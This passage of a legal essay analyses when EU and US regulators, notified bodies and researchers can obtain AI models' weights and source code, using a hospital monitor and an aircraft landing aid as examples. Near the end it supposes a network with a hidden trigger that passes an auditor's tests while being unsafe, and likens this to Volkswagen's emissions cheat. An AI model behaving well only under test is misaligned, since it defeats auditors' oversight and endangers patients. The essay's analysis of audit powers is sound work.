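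Once the monitor is on sale, a market surveillance authority can investigate it. This is normally the national authority that already enforces medical device law. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority gets full access to the documentation and the data sets, again only as far as its task requires. It can obtain the source code on a reasoned request if two conditions are both met:

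- access to the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and
- tests, audits and checks based on the company's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The word "or" makes this condition easier to meet than the rule for notified bodies, which must both exhaust the alternatives and find them insufficient. An authority that can show at the outset that no test would resolve its question should not have to run them all.

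Article 74 names source code but not weights. The monitor's runtime program is source code in the ordinary sense, but the network's weights are in a separate file. It is unclear whether a court would count that file as source code.

The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) lets authorities demand access to embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. It also lets them buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. An authority could therefore buy a monitor and extract the weights without asking anyone.

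A company might object that this evades the two conditions in Article 74. The preamble to the Omnibus says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, may not use a general power to get round the limits on a more specific one. The preamble does not extend this rule to national authorities, but a company's lawyers would probably argue that the same principle applies to them.

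If the monitor's summaries come from a language model on another company's servers, the manufacturer may be unable to answer the authority's questions. Under Article 75(3) (European Commission, *Article 75*), an authority that has made all appropriate efforts to get information about a general-purpose model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office enforces access and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority can use this power only if the system it is investigating is high-risk. It cannot use it to get information from the company that supplied the pressure network, because that network does one task and is not a general-purpose model.

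### Why aircraft follow another route

None of these access rules applies to the landing aid. The AI Act lists medical device law in Section A of its Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly, but it lists civil aviation law in Section B, where almost none apply.

Article 108 of the Act instead amends the EU's 2018 aviation regulation. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy. The Omnibus extended this instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. According to its preamble, this is a technical correction to make sure aviation rules fully cover those requirements. The Commission must still allow for aviation's technical features and must not interfere with the sector's existing certification and enforcement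 system.

The instruction covers what an AI system must achieve, but not what an auditor can see. Aviation law governs that access. Under it, EASA can require companies that hold its certificates to provide information, and it can enter their premises and copy relevant documents and data. EASA need not exhaust other means before asking for a landing aid's weights, though its request must be necessary for its task. The law therefore restricts access to a bedside monitor's weights more explicitly than access to a landing aid's.

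### After the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in regulated products in August 2027. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles on access are in other parts of the Act, but they will not apply to any medical devices before that date.

A manufacturer that sells even one monitor of a given model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not define a significant change, so a manufacturer that retrains the network every year, changing the weights but not the structure, inputs or purpose, could argue that the design is the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these might include monitors sold to public hospitals.

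The Omnibus also adds Article 2(13) to the AI Act, which lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if a product law in Section A already gives equivalent or better protection. Overall protection must not fall as a result. For example, medical device law already requires risk management, so the Commission might exempt device makers from some of the AI Act's risk management duties.

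The final text requires delegated acts for this, and the Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Neither can block an implementing act, the other common form of Commission rule, in this way.

The Commission cannot limit Articles 43 and 74 this way, so the access rules would still apply. But a notified body can demand weights only if it needs them to assess one of the Act's requirements, so a delegated act that removed a requirement for medical devices would also remove that ground for demanding weights.

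Reform of medical device law may bring a larger change. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal to move that law from Section A to Section B. Devices would then be in the same position as aircraft, and the right to request weights under Annex VII would no longer apply to them unless the new device rules included a similar right.

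The industry wants a single set of rules. The trade association MedTech Europe complained in its May 2026 newsletter, *AI Act deal lands*, that the Omnibus had exempted industrial AI but kept medical technology under the high-risk requirements. Before the Omnibus was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that it expected the overlap to be resolved mainly through the reform of device law.

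### The Commission and general-purpose models

The Commission has much wider powers over general-purpose models. The AI Act allows it to evaluate one if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, sets out what it can then demand:

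- access to the source code and the weights
- access to the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees

The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This answers one objection to testing a model on its maker's computers. The rules for notified bodies contain no equivalent.

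The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether the experts have had contracts with the company or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential.

These powers do not cover the pressure network or the landing aid's network, however dangerous a mistake in either would be, because both are built for a single task. The Commission could evaluate the language model that writes the overnight summaries if it is a general-purpose model. It would examine the model itself, so a good result would not show that the model summarises blood pressure recordings accurately. The national authority remains responsible for the monitor.

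### Inspection powers in the United States

US law has no rule specifically about access to weights. The FDA's power to inspect comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets investigators enter a device factory at reasonable times and see and copy the records that the law requires the manufacturer to keep. Since 2022 the FDA has also been able to request device makers' records before or instead of a visit. For "restricted" devices, whose sale or use the agency limits, the inspection power covers all records, files and processes that bear on whether the device breaks the law.

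Section 704 does not mention source code or weights. An investigator could ask for either as part of the design records, but the manufacturer could dispute whether the law requires it to keep them in that form. It would be harder to get either from the supplier of the pressure network, because the FDA's quality rules do not apply to companies that make only components, although the legal definition of a device includes its components.

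The FDA has more leverage before the monitor is sold. If it asks for more information and the manufacturer does not reply within 180 days, the agency treats the usual kind of submission as withdrawn. But Congress has told the FDA to request only what it needs for its decision, and to consider the least burdensome way of getting it. This requirement limits routine requests for weights much as the European emphasis on proportionality does, but it does not set a fixed sequence of steps.

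Secrecy is a weaker objection to a request from the FDA, because the agency's employees commit an offence if they reveal trade secrets they learn through their work.

The FAA's powers are worded more broadly. An applicant for a type certificate must allow any inspection or test the agency needs to determine compliance. A company that makes approved equipment must let the FAA inspect its technical data and products and watch its tests, including tests at a supplier's premises. The FAA can also issue subpoenas in an investigation. It could therefore easily justify a request for the landing aid's weights, especially if they are part of the approved design. But the person who decides whether to ask may be an employee of the applicant, acting on the FAA's behalf.

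### What researchers may do for themselves

Independent researchers have no general right to see a device maker's code, data or weights in the US or the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act has no similar scheme for medical devices or aircraft. The law does give researchers some protection if they examine a product themselves.

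In the US, the main obstacle is section 1201 of copyright law, which prohibits breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and in 2015 allowed security research on cars and on some implanted medical devices and their monitoring systems. The Environmental Protection Agency had opposed opening up car software because it feared that owners would tamper with emission controls. Two months after sending its letter of opposition, the agency accused Volkswagen of tampering with the emission controls in its own cars.

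The exemption has covered lawfully acquired devices more generally since 2018, and the current version lasts until October 2027. It protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in conditions designed to avoid harm. A researcher probably qualifies if she extracts the monitor's firmware to see whether an attacker could suppress a warning. The exemption may not apply if she wants to learn why the network misses falls in patients with irregular heartbeats, because she is looking for a clinical weakness. She can avoid the question by feeding artificial signals into the monitor, which doesn't require bypassing its access controls.

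The exemption does not protect her from other laws or from a contract that forbids reverse engineering. It also does not allow her to distribute a tool for breaking the lock, so another researcher may have to repeat the work to check her results. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on bias and similar flaws in generative AI. It found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over access to their online systems, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change.

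EU law lets a lawful user of a program observe, study and test how it works. It also allows decompiling (reconstructing source code from machine code) for narrower purposes, including making other software work with the program and, since a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, correcting errors. A hospital that owns the monitor could rely on these rights more easily than a researcher who wants to publish its faults.

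### Whether the weights should come last

The case for making access to weights a last resort rests on proportionality. The weights may be most of what the pressure network's supplier has to sell, nobody can undo a leak, and the notified body may also assess the supplier's competitors. Yet the body might learn little that it needs from the weights, because most questions about the monitor concern how often it misses falls, and recordings are better evidence of that.

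One objection is delay, which has different consequences before and after a sale. Before the monitor is certified, the manufacturer loses sales each week that the notified body spends exhausting other means, so the manufacturer has a reason to offer the weights early if they would settle the matter.

Once the monitor is on sale, a delay in getting the code can harm patients. Suppose an update reduces the detection rate from 93% to 85% in 200 intensive care units, each with ten dangerous falls a month. That adds 160 missed falls a month, or 480 if the authority spends three months on documents and tests before it can ask for the code. However, under the 2019 regulation, the authority can order the manufacturer to correct the problem before knowing its cause, as soon as it finds that the monitor endangers patients. Hospital records could show that danger. The authority normally has to give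 the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing the order, but can skip this in an urgent case.

A harder objection is that an auditor must explain why she needs the weights before she has seen them. If someone has hidden a trigger in the network, it may give the right result on all her recordings, and the training data she receives may look clean. She then has no obvious grounds for requesting the weights, even though the network is unsafe. Volkswagen's software would have passed the same kind of check if nobody had driven the cars on ordinary roads.

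Under the Act, she must show that she needs the weights to assess conformity, but she does not have to show that the product is faulty. Suppose the manufacturer relies on a claim that no sensor error within 5 millimetres of mercury can cancel a warning for any of 100 recorded falls. She can argue that no finite number of tests would prove this for every possible error, but that a calculation with the weights might. The argument is weaker for a hidden trigger, which even the weights might not reveal. Nobody can use the power on a medical device before 2028, so it is not yet known how strictly notified bodies and courts will read "all other reasonable means".

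Secure inspection also weakens the case for waiting, because the auditor doesn't need to hold a copy of the weights. A sensible compromise would let auditors run calculations early on, at the supplier's premises or in an enclave, and obtain copies only as a last resort, but the Act does not distinguish between these two kinds of access.

The EU's 2024 product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, allows an injured patient with a plausible claim to ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
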